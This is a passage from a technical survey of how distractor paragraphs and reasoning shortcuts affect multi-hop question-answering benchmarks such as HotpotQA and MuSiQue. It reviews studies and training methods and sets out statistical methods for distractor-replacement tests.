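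The researchers also simulated a filter that removes unwanted search results. They started with two contexts of 131,000 tokens, one with 80% hard and 20% random passages and the other with the reverse. They removed hard passages from the mostly hard context and random passages from the mostly random one until 27,000 tokens remained in each. Down to 47,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B improved about equally in both. Results for the two contexts diverged only at the end, when hard passages made up 3% of the first and 97% of the second. A filter that removes half the misleading passages may therefore appear to work only because it shortens the text.

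Which passages are hard also depends on the search method. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) compared search methods as the context grew and found that reordering the results with a graph-based method reduced the harm from distractors. Distractor difficulty matters in training too. *LongTraceRL* (2026) kept the questions and gold passages identical and varied only the training distractors. The average score was 55.7 with random distractors and 59.0 with the most confusable ones, apparently because random documents were too easy to dismiss.

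None of these curves would have predicted single-paragraph BERT's 22-point loss on re-drawn distractors. The old and new sets contained the same number of distractors and came from the same kind of search, so both would fall at the same point on each curve.

### Where the gold paragraphs stand

HotpotQA shuffles its ten paragraphs, which averages out any effect of their order. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, measured that effect. They gave models 18 documents, two gold and 16 distractors, and moved the gold ones between the beginning, middle and end of the text. On two-step MuSiQue questions, Ministral-8B got these shares of answers exactly right:

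| Documents given | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Two gold documents only | 37.40 |
| With distractors, both gold at the beginning | 29.71 |
| With distractors, one at the beginning and one in the middle | 21.54 |
| With distractors, both in the middle | 18.67 |

The same number of distractors lowered the model's score by either 8 or 19 points, depending on where the gold documents were placed. The distance between the two gold documents mattered much less, as long as both were in the same third of the text.

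Zhang and colleagues call this a "weakest link" effect because a split pair scored below the average of the two unsplit positions. Most of that gap may come from multiplying two probabilities. If a model must find both documents and finds each one independently, the expected score for the split pair is √(29.71 × 18.67), or about 23.6, which is only two points above the actual score.

They also told the models which two documents contained the answer. When the gold documents came last, this hint raised MuSiQue scores by 5 to 11 points, so part of the loss came from failing to find the evidence. They point out that the hint cuts the search from 18 documents to two, which may also make the facts easier to combine.

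According to the abstract, models that reason at length before answering score as well with distractors as they do with only the gold documents. This is doubtful for MuSiQue, where Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode scored 44.70 with only the gold documents, while the paper reports scores of roughly 10 to 35 with distractors. The claim is more plausible for NeoQA, the other main dataset, which uses invented news events.

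The study's check for memorized answers is weak too. Without documents, every model scored close to zero on MuSiQue. Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly zero, compared with 9% in *LastingBench*. The model probably declined to answer, so it may still have known some of the answers.

### How similarity affects reasoning models

Lee and colleagues, whose misleading text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue by 50 points, also sorted questions by how closely the added text resembled them. As the resemblance grew, accuracy fell and the models reasoned for longer. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, which suggests that the models used the extra reasoning on text that looked relevant.

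However, the sorted distractors were a mix of random documents, unrelated chat histories and text that a language model had written to mislead. The closest matches were presumably mostly the misleading text, so the effects of resemblance and intent to mislead can't be separated using the accuracy curve.

Which type of distractor does the most harm also depends on the model and dataset, so a result for one combination cannot be assumed to hold for another. On *MultihopRAG*, another multi-hop dataset, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0 without distractors, 63.3 with misleading text and 41.0 with a random document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0 without distractors, but misleading text lowered its score to 33.0 and a random document only to 81.0. On a third dataset, *SealQA*, misleading text lowered Gemini's score by less than two points.

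Lee and colleagues also raised the number of misleading texts from zero to ten, but reported the models' uncertainty instead of their accuracy. Uncertainty rose steadily. The measure uses the ten most uncertain tokens in each answer. A longer answer has more chances to contain very uncertain tokens, so some of the rise may reflect longer answers.

### Documents between the two gold paragraphs

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) reused the 1,000 HotpotQA questions that Tang and colleagues had split into two parts. They discarded every question that their models could answer from one gold paragraph or none. Only 182 remained, although human checkers had earlier approved all 1,000 as multi-hop. They then translated the questions and paragraphs into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

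Their main model, Gemma-3-27B, averaged 45.69 F1 when everything was in the language of the question. The score fell to 44.65 when only the bridge paragraph was in another language, and to 39.31 when only the answer paragraph was. The model therefore seems to make little use of the bridge paragraph. It also sometimes answered the whole question correctly after failing to name the bridge entity, as in up to a third of its correct answers to Chinese questions.

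The distractor experiment used only these suspicious cases. The researchers inserted more and more documents between the two gold paragraphs, some on topics close to the bridge paragraph and others from unrelated questions. Both kinds lowered F1, but the related ones lowered it more. Putting the answer paragraph before the bridge paragraph lowered it again. The paper shows these changes only as curves, without numerical values.

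The model was apparently using the bridge paragraph even when it couldn't name the entity in it. Otherwise, documents resembling that paragraph should have hurt its performance no more than other distractors did. This weakens the usual interpretation of Tang and colleagues' results, that failing the first part of a question is a sign that the model skipped the first step.

The size of the losses is harder to interpret because the researchers chose cases that the model had answered correctly in the original layout, so almost any change, even a harmless one, would lower the score. The comparison between related and unrelated documents is more reliable, since both depart from that layout in the same way. There are also few underlying questions, perhaps a few dozen in each language.

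Results on the 182 questions show that distractors still lowered the score on some questions after Meng and colleagues had removed those their models could answer from a single paragraph. A model can take both reasoning steps and still pick the wrong document when several look alike, so a lower score under noise does not necessarily mean that the original score came from shortcuts. Testing for shortcuts would require withholding a gold paragraph at each level of noise, which none of these studies did.

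## Benchmarks and training methods built to remove the shortcuts

If weak distractors inflate scores on HotpotQA, single-paragraph models should score lower on a benchmark built without them. Researchers have built two such benchmarks, and single-paragraph models did score lower on both. But the choice of questions seems to have mattered more than the choice of distractors, and neither benchmark got rid of the shortcuts.

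### 2WikiMultiHopQA

In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated 192,606 questions from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, Wikidata lists Summit Entertainment as the distributor of *La La Land* and Bernd Eichinger as the founder of Summit Entertainment. A template turns these two facts into a question about who founded the company that distributed the film. They kept such a pair of facts only if the film's Wikipedia paragraph mentioned the company but not the founder. For distractors, they took the 50 paragraphs most similar to the question by TF-IDF and usually kept eight of the same type as the gold paragraphs.

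Single-paragraph BERT scored 64.6 F1 on HotpotQA and 55.9 on the new benchmark. Ho and colleagues take this 8.7-point drop as evidence that many of their questions require multi-hop reasoning. But the original HotpotQA model, which reads all ten paragraphs together, fell about twice as far, from 58.54 to 40.95. If the new benchmark had mainly removed single-paragraph shortcuts, the single-paragraph model should have lost more.

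How the researchers divided the questions probably explains some of the 8.7 points. They ran a single-paragraph model on the whole collection, always testing it on questions it had not trained on, and it averaged 86.7 F1. It solved 154,878 questions, about 80% of the total, despite the templates and the type-matched distractors. Some of its correct answers were lucky guesses, since about half of the questions involve a comparison. The researchers put the solved questions into the training set and drew the development and test sets from the rest. The 55.9 F1 score therefore comes only from questions that the same kind of model had already failed, and Phang and colleagues found that selecting questions this way puts a model at a disadvantage.

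### How MuSiQue works

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds multi-hop questions by joining single-hop ones. If a model gets each step right with probability p, following all k steps succeeds with probability at most pᵏ. Answering the last step without the earlier ones succeeds with some probability r, however long the chain is. If p is 0.9, following a four-step chain succeeds at most about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time does better. The researchers wanted questions for which r is smaller than pᵏ.

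One of their questions asks who succeeded the first President of Namibia. The method works like this:

1. Collect single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD. Discard any question for which none of five trained models gets even part of the answer, since it is probably faulty.
2. Find pairs in which the answer to one question is a name that appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, so it fits "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
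3. Check that neither question can be skipped. Blank out the name in the second question, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and give it to two trained models with its gold paragraph and nine distractors. Reject the pair if they still tend to find the answer. Also reject it if models can answer the first question without any paragraph.
4. Join the remaining pairs into chains of two to four steps.
5. Divide the chains so that no single-hop question, answer or paragraph from the training set appears in the development or test set.
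6. Add distractors to make 20 paragraphs. The search query combines the single-hop questions with the linking names removed, and it searches only the gold paragraphs of the questions from step 1.
7. Have crowd workers write each chain as one natural question.
8. Give each question an unanswerable twin. Choose one step and make sure that none of the paragraphs contains its answer.

Step 3 was the strictest, and only 26.5% of the second questions passed. The result was 24,814 answerable questions. The twins work like the sufficiency test on HotpotQA, in which a model gets credit only if it recognises which version it can answer.

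Trivedi and colleagues then trained the same models on about 20,000 questions from each benchmark. These are the F1 scores for answers:

| Reader | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Single-paragraph model | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that never sees the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that never sees the paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

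The single-paragraph model scored about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The best multi-hop model scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, 28 points below people. The paper describes this gap as three times as wide as before, which must be a comparison with HotpotQA, because the gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA was only 3.4 points.

When the test also included unanswerable counterparts of the questions, the single-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best multi-hop model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The test's design partly explains the 2.3, since a model that reads one paragraph can rarely tell that a fact is missing from the others.

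### Which step lowered the scores

The researchers rebuilt MuSiQue several times, changing one step each time. The second model in this table, Longformer, reads all the paragraphs together:

| Version | Single-paragraph model | Longformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finished MuSiQue | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| No check for skippable steps | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary random division into sets | 85.1 | 87.3 |

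Drawing the distractors from the pool of gold paragraphs lowered the single-paragraph model's score by about 10 points, and the check for skippable steps lowered it by 27. This fits the manual classification of HotpotQA's bridge questions, in which about a third would have been answerable from one paragraph even with perfect distractors. The two effects are not fully separate, though, because the check tests each question with nine distractors and so favours questions for which confusing distractors exist. Choosing such questions seems to be easier than finding strong distractors for existing questions.

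Splitting the questions randomly had the largest effect, but this problem comes mostly from how MuSiQue builds its questions. Many question chains share parts, so without step 5 a model can remember answers from training.

Adding distractors didn't block the single-paragraph shortcut. When the context grew from 10 paragraphs to 20, the single-paragraph model's score rose from 28.0 to 32.0, while Longformer's fell from 54.1 to 42.3. These two results suggest that the longer context mainly made reading harder, though Trivedi and colleagues conclude that it makes the benchmark harder to cheat on.

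Step 6 did fix a different weakness, which was that a model could pick out the gold paragraphs without seeing the question. A model tested this way had an F1 of 67.6 on HotpotQA and 92.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue it scored 0, but this rose to 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia. HotpotQA's gold paragraphs therefore differ from its distractors in ways that don't depend on the question. Single-paragraph BERT's drop in performance on re-drawn distractors was weaker evidence of this.

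### Shortcuts that remain in MuSiQue

Trivedi and colleagues found some remaining shortcuts themselves. They repeated the check from step 3 on the finished development questions, using models trained on MuSiQue, and 79% of the later steps passed. A model could still answer the other 21% without the earlier answer.

The MuSiQue paper also measures disconnected reasoning with the DiRe probe, which never gives a model all the gold paragraphs at once. On MuSiQue, the model scored 37.8 on the probe and 47.3 on the ordinary test. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the scores were 63.4 and 79.5. The probe score was therefore about 80% of the ordinary score on both datasets. The single-paragraph model's results are slightly more favorable to MuSiQue, since it reached 64% of the best model's score there and 75% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Much of the 30-point fall may therefore come from harder questions rather than fewer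 shortcuts.

Some MuSiQue questions may also be hard because a needed fact is missing from the passages. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) had a language model judge whether the retrieved passages contained the fact needed at each step. At 27.3% of the steps, the search had found the gold passage but the judge could not find the fact in it. A stricter count in the same paper gives about 9%, which is more plausible. Questions have 2.6 steps on average, so if 27.3% of the steps lacked their fact and the gaps were independent, only about 43% of the questions would be answerable, but current models give exactly correct answers to more than that.

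### Current models on MuSiQue

In October 2026, Sánchez, Dehnad and Siero (2026), in *Toryx Stratum*, tested eleven models on 300 MuSiQue questions, each with about 45 passages. They then tested the best five on HotpotQA, with about 35 passages per question:

| Model | HotpotQA EM | HotpotQA F1 | MuSiQue EM | MuSiQue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.7 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 77.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 69.7 | 81.9 | 66.7 | 78.6 |
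| Grok 4.6 | 64.0 | 79.1 | 62.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-6.1 | 62.3 | 78.9 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3 | 80.1 | 58.0 | 74.5 |

The 28-point gap between people and machines has essentially closed, although the crowd workers' 2021 score of 78.0 F1 came from a different sample with fewer paragraphs. MuSiQue is also no longer much harder than HotpotQA for these models, which score only one to six F1 points lower on it.

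These scores don't show how the models found their answers, and the closed-book tests suggest that some came from memory. The system that Sánchez and colleagues evaluated provides some indirect evidence. It selects up to ten passages for a smaller model, which got 64.5% of the answers exactly right when the selection included every gold passage and 12.7% (7 of 55) when at least one was missing. A model that relied mainly on shortcuts or memory should have lost less accuracy. But the missing passage may often have been the one with the answer, the affected questions may have been harder, and the model was allowed to decline to answer.

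The same model still does worse with distractors. On a separate set of questions, adding them to the gold passages lowered its exact match from 68.0 to 52.5 on MuSiQue, from 75.5 to 64.0 on HotpotQA, and from 84.0 to 78.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Training on the reasoning steps

Instead of building a new benchmark, researchers can change how they train models. Retraining on selected distractors or on AddDoc's false paragraphs recovered most of the lost points, but this was weak evidence that a model had learned to combine paragraphs, and the same doubt applies to newer training methods.

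Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, trained a model to mark the supporting sentences and state the chain of facts behind the answer, besides answering the question. The two extra tasks raised its F1 from 77.9 to 79.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 66.4 to 69.4 on a small part of HotpotQA.

They tested for one particular shortcut. Supporting sentences are often the first in their paragraphs, so a model can learn to look there. To disturb this pattern, the researchers added one or two sentences to each paragraph, either unrelated to it or harmless, such as a remark that the film is nice. These are the relative drops in exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA:

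| Added to each paragraph | Trained on answers only | Trained on all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 13.4% | 8.9% |
| Related sentence | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Related, then unrelated | 12.3% | 9.1% |
| Unrelated, then related | 19.0% | 14.5% |

The extra tasks reduced the drop every time except on the HotpotQA questions, where the results were mixed. With an unrelated sentence, for example, the drop on those questions grew from 3.0% to 5.1%.

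The benefit did not carry over to changed questions. The researchers replaced each bridge question with one of its sub-questions and reversed the comparisons. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model trained only on answers fell from 72.0 to 37.1 EM, and the one trained on all three tasks fell from 73.6 to 34.2. Stating the chain of facts correctly hardly helped the second model, which then answered 37.5% of the changed questions correctly, little better than its overall rate. Its training had made it less dependent on the position of a sentence but had not taught it to use the steps it could list. The distractor paragraphs stayed in place, so these tests can't show whether it still looked for the only answer of the right type.

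### Training on incomplete evidence

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, went after the single-paragraph shortcut more directly. They wanted a model to be unsure of an answer, even a correct one, when the text didn't support it. They made three kinds of evidence-poor example from HotpotQA:

- the sentence containing the answer, alone
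- that sentence with irrelevant text
- one gold paragraph with one distractor

Simply penalising confidence on these examples could also make the model unsure when the evidence is complete. To avoid this, the method trains two answering components on top of the same network. One learns to answer from poor evidence, and so learns the shortcuts, while the other is trained to make predictions that differ from the first's. The model also trains on sentences that appear to be sufficient evidence. It selects those that raise its confidence when added and lower it when removed.

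The single-paragraph baseline scored 68.65 F1 on the development questions, and the full method scored 70.21. Lee and colleagues collected the 1,653 questions on which the baseline scored zero. When the baseline read two paragraphs together, it scored 30.07 on these questions, and the full method scored 44.57.

The most convincing result is that the new model scored only 32.61 when it had to answer from one paragraph at a time, less than half the baseline's 68.65. So it had largely stopped answering from single paragraphs, although some of the drop may be because it wasn't used to single-paragraph input.

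It is less clear that the evidence-poor examples were responsible for the gain on hard questions:

| Training | All questions | The 1,653 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.21 | 44.57 |
| Simple penalty on confidence | 69.64 | 42.54 |
| Without the sufficient-evidence examples | 68.51 | 40.78 |
| Without either kind of example | 66.42 | 40.75 |

When training included no sufficient-evidence examples, adding evidence-poor examples improved results by two points overall and by almost nothing on the hard questions. They may have helped more when combined with sufficient-evidence examples. All the irrelevant text came from HotpotQA's own distractors, and Lee and colleagues did not test the model on other distractors, so it could still have learned what those particular paragraphs look like.

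### Reinforcement learning with false chains

Reinforcement learning lets a model try many responses and rewards the better ones. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, applied it to long texts, using the false chains described earlier as distractors. They also removed questions that a single piece of evidence could settle. To find these, a second model measures how surprising the right answer is, ℓ, given the question and some evidence E. The value of the evidence is

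V(E) = (ℓ(∅) − ℓ(E)) / ℓ(∅)

where ∅ means no evidence. They discarded a question if any single piece of evidence had more than 80% of the value of all the pieces together. Suppose ℓ is 2.0 without evidence, 0.5 with the answer paragraph and 0.2 with both gold paragraphs. The values are 0.75 and 0.9, and 0.75 is more than 80% of 0.9, so the question goes.

This filter would discard the bonobo question, but probably also the one about Ralph Hefferline's university. That question is multi-hop only because of its distractors, which the filter isn't given.

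During training, the model keeps a list of evidence and earns rewards for adding a useful piece, linking two pieces or dropping a misleading one. Gao and Marttinen compared this with simpler rewards on the same training questions. These are the scores on LongBench v2, a separate test of reading long documents:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 38.0 | 43.7 |
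| Reward for the right answer only | 32.0 | 38.8 | 43.5 |
| Best of the simpler methods | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.8 |
| Full method | 36.6 | 43.5 | 48.8 |

Without the new rewards, the filtered questions and false chains raised scores by at most 2.1 points and did not raise the largest model's score (second row), so most of the improvement seems to come from the rewards. Removing the reward for adding evidence lowered the LongBench score most, and removing the reward for dropping evidence left the most distractors on the list. Gao and Marttinen did not train a version without the filter or without the false chains, so the contribution of each is unknown.

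*Lost in the Noise* (Lee and colleagues) reports that rewarding only right answers did not help on MuSiQue either. With random documents added, Qwen3-4B scored 60.4 before this training and 58.6 after it. An additional reward raised the score to 63.2, while ordinary training on examples cut it to 28.7.

The full method's gains on LongBench v2 suggest that its models learned to do more than spot one kind of false chain. The evidence that they discard distractors is narrower, because it comes from 150 questions whose distractors were made the same way as those in training. Gao and Marttinen don't report how the models perform when a gold paragraph is missing. The 2021 model's score fell by half on that test.

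## How to design a distractor-replacement test and read its result

The size of a model's score drop on new distractors is hard to interpret by itself. On the same re-drawn paragraphs, single-paragraph BERT lost 22 points, while a RoBERTa model with no multi-hop training lost 0.2. Most of the effort in a good test therefore goes into ruling out explanations other than the loss of a shortcut the model relied on, and much of that work has to happen before the model is run.

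### Building the new context

Besides the question, the answer and the gold paragraphs, some other features of the context can change a score and should stay the same:

- Each new paragraph replaces an old one, which keeps the total at ten.
- The new paragraphs are about as long as the old ones.
- The gold paragraphs keep their places in the order. Moving them from the beginning to the middle cost Ministral-8B 11 points.
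- All ten paragraphs come from the same copy of Wikipedia and the same extraction program. Otherwise a model may react to stray spaces and brackets.

Jiang and Bansal require that a new context keep the original answer valid, stay close to the old context, and contain no shortcut that leads to a single answer. Eight paragraphs are unlikely to block every shortcut, so it helps to decide in advance which kind to block. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* lists four kinds, based on answer type, overlapping words, statistical bias and position. For the bonobo question, a paragraph about another animal with a former name would block the answer-type shortcut. A paragraph about a renamed nature reserve would repeat the word "formerly" but leave the bonobo as the only animal.

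### Keeping one right answer

A replacement paragraph can spoil a question by supporting a second answer, so that a careful reader is marked wrong, or by giving away the right answer, so that a model doesn't need the gold paragraphs. Mavi and colleagues warn dataset builders about the second problem. In one of their examples, the question is who was president of the United States in the year World War II began. The question writer expects the reader to combine two texts, but a third might mention both Roosevelt's presidency and the outbreak of the war.

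Searching the new paragraphs for the answer catches most of those that give it away, though it would miss "Bombay" when the answer is "Mumbai". The search can also make a test easier. If the answer is New York, it rejects every paragraph that mentions the city, including some of the most confusing ones. Researchers should therefore report how many candidate paragraphs they rejected.

A search can't find second answers, so someone has to read the questions with their new paragraphs. If a checker finds no faults in n randomly chosen questions, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n. That upper limit is 6% for the 50 questions that Jiang and Bansal read, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 questions. A 6% fault rate could explain all of a three-point drop in score, but it hardly matters when the drop is 20 points.

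Measuring whether people find the new version harder is also worthwhile. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, did this for test questions they had edited by hand. They answered at least 100 questions from each of four datasets, before and after editing, and nobody answered questions they had edited themselves. Their score fell from 94.3 to 93.9 on film reviews and from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref, a reading test about what pronouns and similar expressions refer to. They call human performance comparable across the two versions, but the human loss of 6.8 points on Quoref is nearly half the 15.1 points lost by the model they tested. With so few questions, some of the human loss may be due to chance.

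### Which controls to run

The comparison between old and new distractors needs several others beside it:

| Control | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Original distractors in a different order | How many answers change without new text |
| A plain re-draw with the original search | The cost of new distractors that nobody chose to be misleading |
| Brief training on the new kind of distractor | The part of the fall due to unfamiliarity |
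| A model never trained on the dataset | The same, with no risk of teaching new shortcuts |
| A single-paragraph model | How many questions one paragraph still settles |
| The question with no paragraphs | Memory and guessing |

Reordering takes the least work of these and is easy to forget. Some answers change for trivial reasons. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, note that the same language model can respond differently on different hardware, even with random sampling switched off.

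A plain re-draw matters most when the main test uses selected paragraphs, because it shows whether the selection made any difference.

Retraining is easier to interpret when it uses few examples, so Liu and colleagues retrained on several different amounts of data. One of their models, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, lost accuracy when the researchers added the words "and true is true". Retraining on a hundred examples closed more than 90% of the gap, so the model's original training data had probably just lacked such sentences. Retraining barely helped with misspelled words, even for a version of the model that read words letter by letter. BERT's two-thirds recovery came after training on a whole training set, so it is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity alone caused the drop. The single-paragraph model should get the same retraining as the model under test. If both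 recover equally, the recovery isn't evidence that the model under test combines paragraphs.

Researchers used to run a model with no paragraphs mainly to check whether it could guess the answers from the questions. On one task in bAbI, an older benchmark of short artificial stories, a model that saw only the question scored 91%, while the best ordinary model scored 93%, according to the same survey of shortcuts. With large language models, this control is also the main way to check whether a model is answering from memory.

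### How shortcuts inflate a score

Suppose a model answers a share c of the questions by combining facts and always gets these right. On the rest it tries a shortcut, which succeeds with probability g. Its score is

s = c + (1 − c)g

If c is 0.2 and g is 0.6, the score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. If new distractors cut g to 0.3, the score drops 24 points to 0.44, even though the model combines facts as often as before.

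It is tempting to work backwards from the two scores to c. That doesn't work. Rearranging the formula gives 1 − s = (1 − c)(1 − g), so for the scores before (s₁) and after (s₂),

(1 − s₂) / (1 − s₁) = (1 − g₂) / (1 − g₁)

and c has cancelled out. All of these models would score 0.68 and then 0.44:

| c | g before | g after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
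| 0.44 | 0.43 | 0 |

The first row is close to the real case of single-paragraph BERT on the re-drawn distractors.

The lower score does limit c, because even if g is 0, the model can't have combined facts on more than 44% of the questions. The limit is probably lower for HotpotQA's bridge questions, because Min and colleagues judged 34% of their sample to be answerable from one paragraph whatever the distractors. If a model got all of those right, and they made up the same share of the questions it tried by shortcut, g would be at least 0.34. With a score of 0.44, c would then be at most 0.15.

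To fix c, one needs an estimate of g from somewhere else. A single-paragraph model's score is the obvious candidate, since such a model has only shortcuts. The formula becomes

c = (s − g) / (1 − g)

DecompRC scored 70.57 on the original distractors and single-paragraph BERT scored 67.08, which gives c = 3.49 / 32.92, or about 0.11. On the re-drawn distractors they scored 59.07 and 44.68, and the same calculation gives 0.26. But c should be the same both times, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

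The figure of 0.26 depends on both systems being equally good at shortcuts, which they probably weren't on the re-drawn paragraphs. DecompRC's reader for sub-questions was trained only on single-hop questions, and Min, Zhong and colleagues found that this kind of training made a model less sensitive to new distractors. Some of DecompRC's larger lead may therefore come from this lower sensitivity rather than from combining facts, which would make 0.26 too high.

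The calculation also assumes that shortcuts work equally often on all questions. BERT's score is an average over the whole test, whereas g concerns only the questions that the other model *didn't* answer by combining facts. Call BERT's success rate on the remaining questions t, and its overall score h. Then h = ct + (1 − c)g, and subtracting this from s gives

c = (s − h) / (1 − t)

With the original distractors, DecompRC's lead over BERT, s − h, is 3.49 points. The share of questions on which DecompRC combined facts, c, would be 0.035 if BERT failed all of those questions, and 0.35 if BERT got 90% of them right by some shortcut. So the lead is compatible with DecompRC reasoning across paragraphs on very few questions, or on quite a lot of questions that mostly didn't need it.

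Combining facts can also fail. DecompRC can get its first sub-question wrong when a new paragraph offers a second possible answer. In that case the new distractors lower c, or at least the number of right answers that come from combining facts, and the formula wrongly attributes this drop to the shortcut.

Memory causes the opposite mistake, because the formula counts remembered answers as part of c. Dropping the questions that the model answers correctly without any paragraphs removes most of this problem. The formula also treats every answer as either right or wrong, which suits exact match, so the estimates above are only rough because they use F1.

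### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter replaces four of the eight distractors in each of 1,000 questions. A model gets 670 right before the change and 470 after it. These two totals leave out the most useful information, which is what happened to each question:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 440 | 230 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 300 |

The model lost 230 questions and gained 30. If the new distractors made no difference, a changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the 260 changes should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

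(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = 200² / 260 ≈ 153.8

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so chance is very unlikely to explain a value of 153.8. Some researchers use a slightly more cautious formula. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which would give 152.3 here. The 740 questions whose result stayed the same do not enter the calculation.

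A fall of 20 points hardly needs a test, but pairing the questions matters more when the effect is small. Suppose the model had lost 60 questions and gained 30, a fall of three points. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 10, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries. If a researcher treated the scores of 67% and 64% as coming from two separate sets of questions, a gap that large in either direction would be expected by chance about one time in six. Kübler and colleagues calculate that this mistake can more than double the apparent uncertainty when two models agree on most questions.

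Their formula for the power of the test also gives the number of questions an experiment needs. If about 10% of answers change, a test needs roughly 700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall. With the 250 questions on which Bhuiya and colleagues tested GPT-4, the fall would have to be about five points for the same chance of detection.

Testing only the 670 questions that the model got right at first saves money but is a mistake, because the score on those questions can only go down, so even a harmless change will seem to do damage. The 30 gains give a rough estimate of how many losses are noise, and the run with reordered distractors gives a better one.

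McNemar's test requires answers scored as right or wrong. For F1 scores, *IRTIQA* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the questions by how much their scores changed. It also applies the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a study makes several comparisons, because one of many will often look significant by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) adds a correction for related questions, since two HotpotQA questions about the same article are not fully independent evidence. All of these tests treat the new distractors as fixed. An experimenter has to draw several sets of distractors to learn how much the result depends on which paragraphs were chosen.

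### Where the 230 wrong answers came from

The next step is to trace each of the 230 lost answers to a paragraph. Suppose the result is this:

| Source of the wrong answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| One of the four new paragraphs | 180 |
| One of the four remaining distractors | 20 |
| A gold paragraph | 25 |
| None of them | 5 |

Of the 200 wrong answers that came from a distractor, 180 (90%) came from a new one. Four of the eight distractors were new, so a model choosing among them at random would pick a new one half the time. This model was evidently more likely to take a wrong answer from a new distractor than from an old one. Replacing only four distractors allows this comparison. If all eight were new, every wrong answer from a distractor would come from a new one, and we could learn much less from the count.

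To confirm that the paragraph that supplied the wrong answer caused the error, the experimenter can replace it with the original distractor and run the model again. If this restores the right answer much more often than replacing one of the other new paragraphs does, that paragraph caused the error.

The 25 wrong answers from gold paragraphs need a different explanation, because the model did not take them from a distractor. A model that now answers "common chimpanzee" still found the paragraph on the bonobo but picked the wrong species from it.

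Even the 180 cases may not all be lost shortcuts. The model may have followed two steps but missed a detail, as with the question about the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their playoff games. Or the new paragraph may contain a second right answer.

### What else could explain the fall

At least four things can lower a score when the distractors change. The model may have lost a shortcut, the new text may be unfamiliar, some questions may have become ambiguous, or the model may cope badly with distracting text of any kind. They predict different results elsewhere:

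| Explanation | People | A model not trained on the dataset | Questions for which the model needs both gold paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost shortcut | Little change | Falls if it uses the same cue | Little change |
| Unfamiliar distractors | Little change | Little change | May fall |
| Ambiguous questions | Fall | Falls | Fall if ambiguous |
| General distractibility | Little change | Often falls | Fall |

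The last column is the most useful for telling a lost shortcut from distractibility. It covers questions that need both gold paragraphs, which can be identified by running the DiRe probe on the original distractors. The probe put 17.5 of XLNet's 71.9 points in this group. If the new distractors lower scores mainly on the other questions, where one gold paragraph was enough, a lost shortcut is the likely cause. If scores fall equally in both groups, the model is probably just easy to distract. The results should be compared with those from the reordered distractors, because the group that needs both paragraphs will include some answers that almost any change would alter.

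Another way to check for distractibility is to use irrelevant paragraphs of the same length. For DeepSeek-R1 on MuSiQue, a random document lowered performance nearly as much as misleading text did, so the loss of a shortcut could explain very little of the drop.

If people and several unrelated models all choose the same "wrong" answer, the question may be ambiguous, and someone should reread it. Retraining a model is a poor way to check for ambiguity, since the model can learn which of two defensible answers the benchmark marks as correct.

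Unfamiliarity and a lost shortcut are harder to separate than the table suggests. A model that has learned what HotpotQA's distractors look like can use this to find the gold paragraphs, which is also a shortcut. It stops working when the distractors are replaced, and the model learns a new version of it when retrained. The original score may therefore have been inflated even if a retrained model recovers. The recovery does show that a model of that kind can answer the new questions.

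### Why a steady score doesn't prove reasoning

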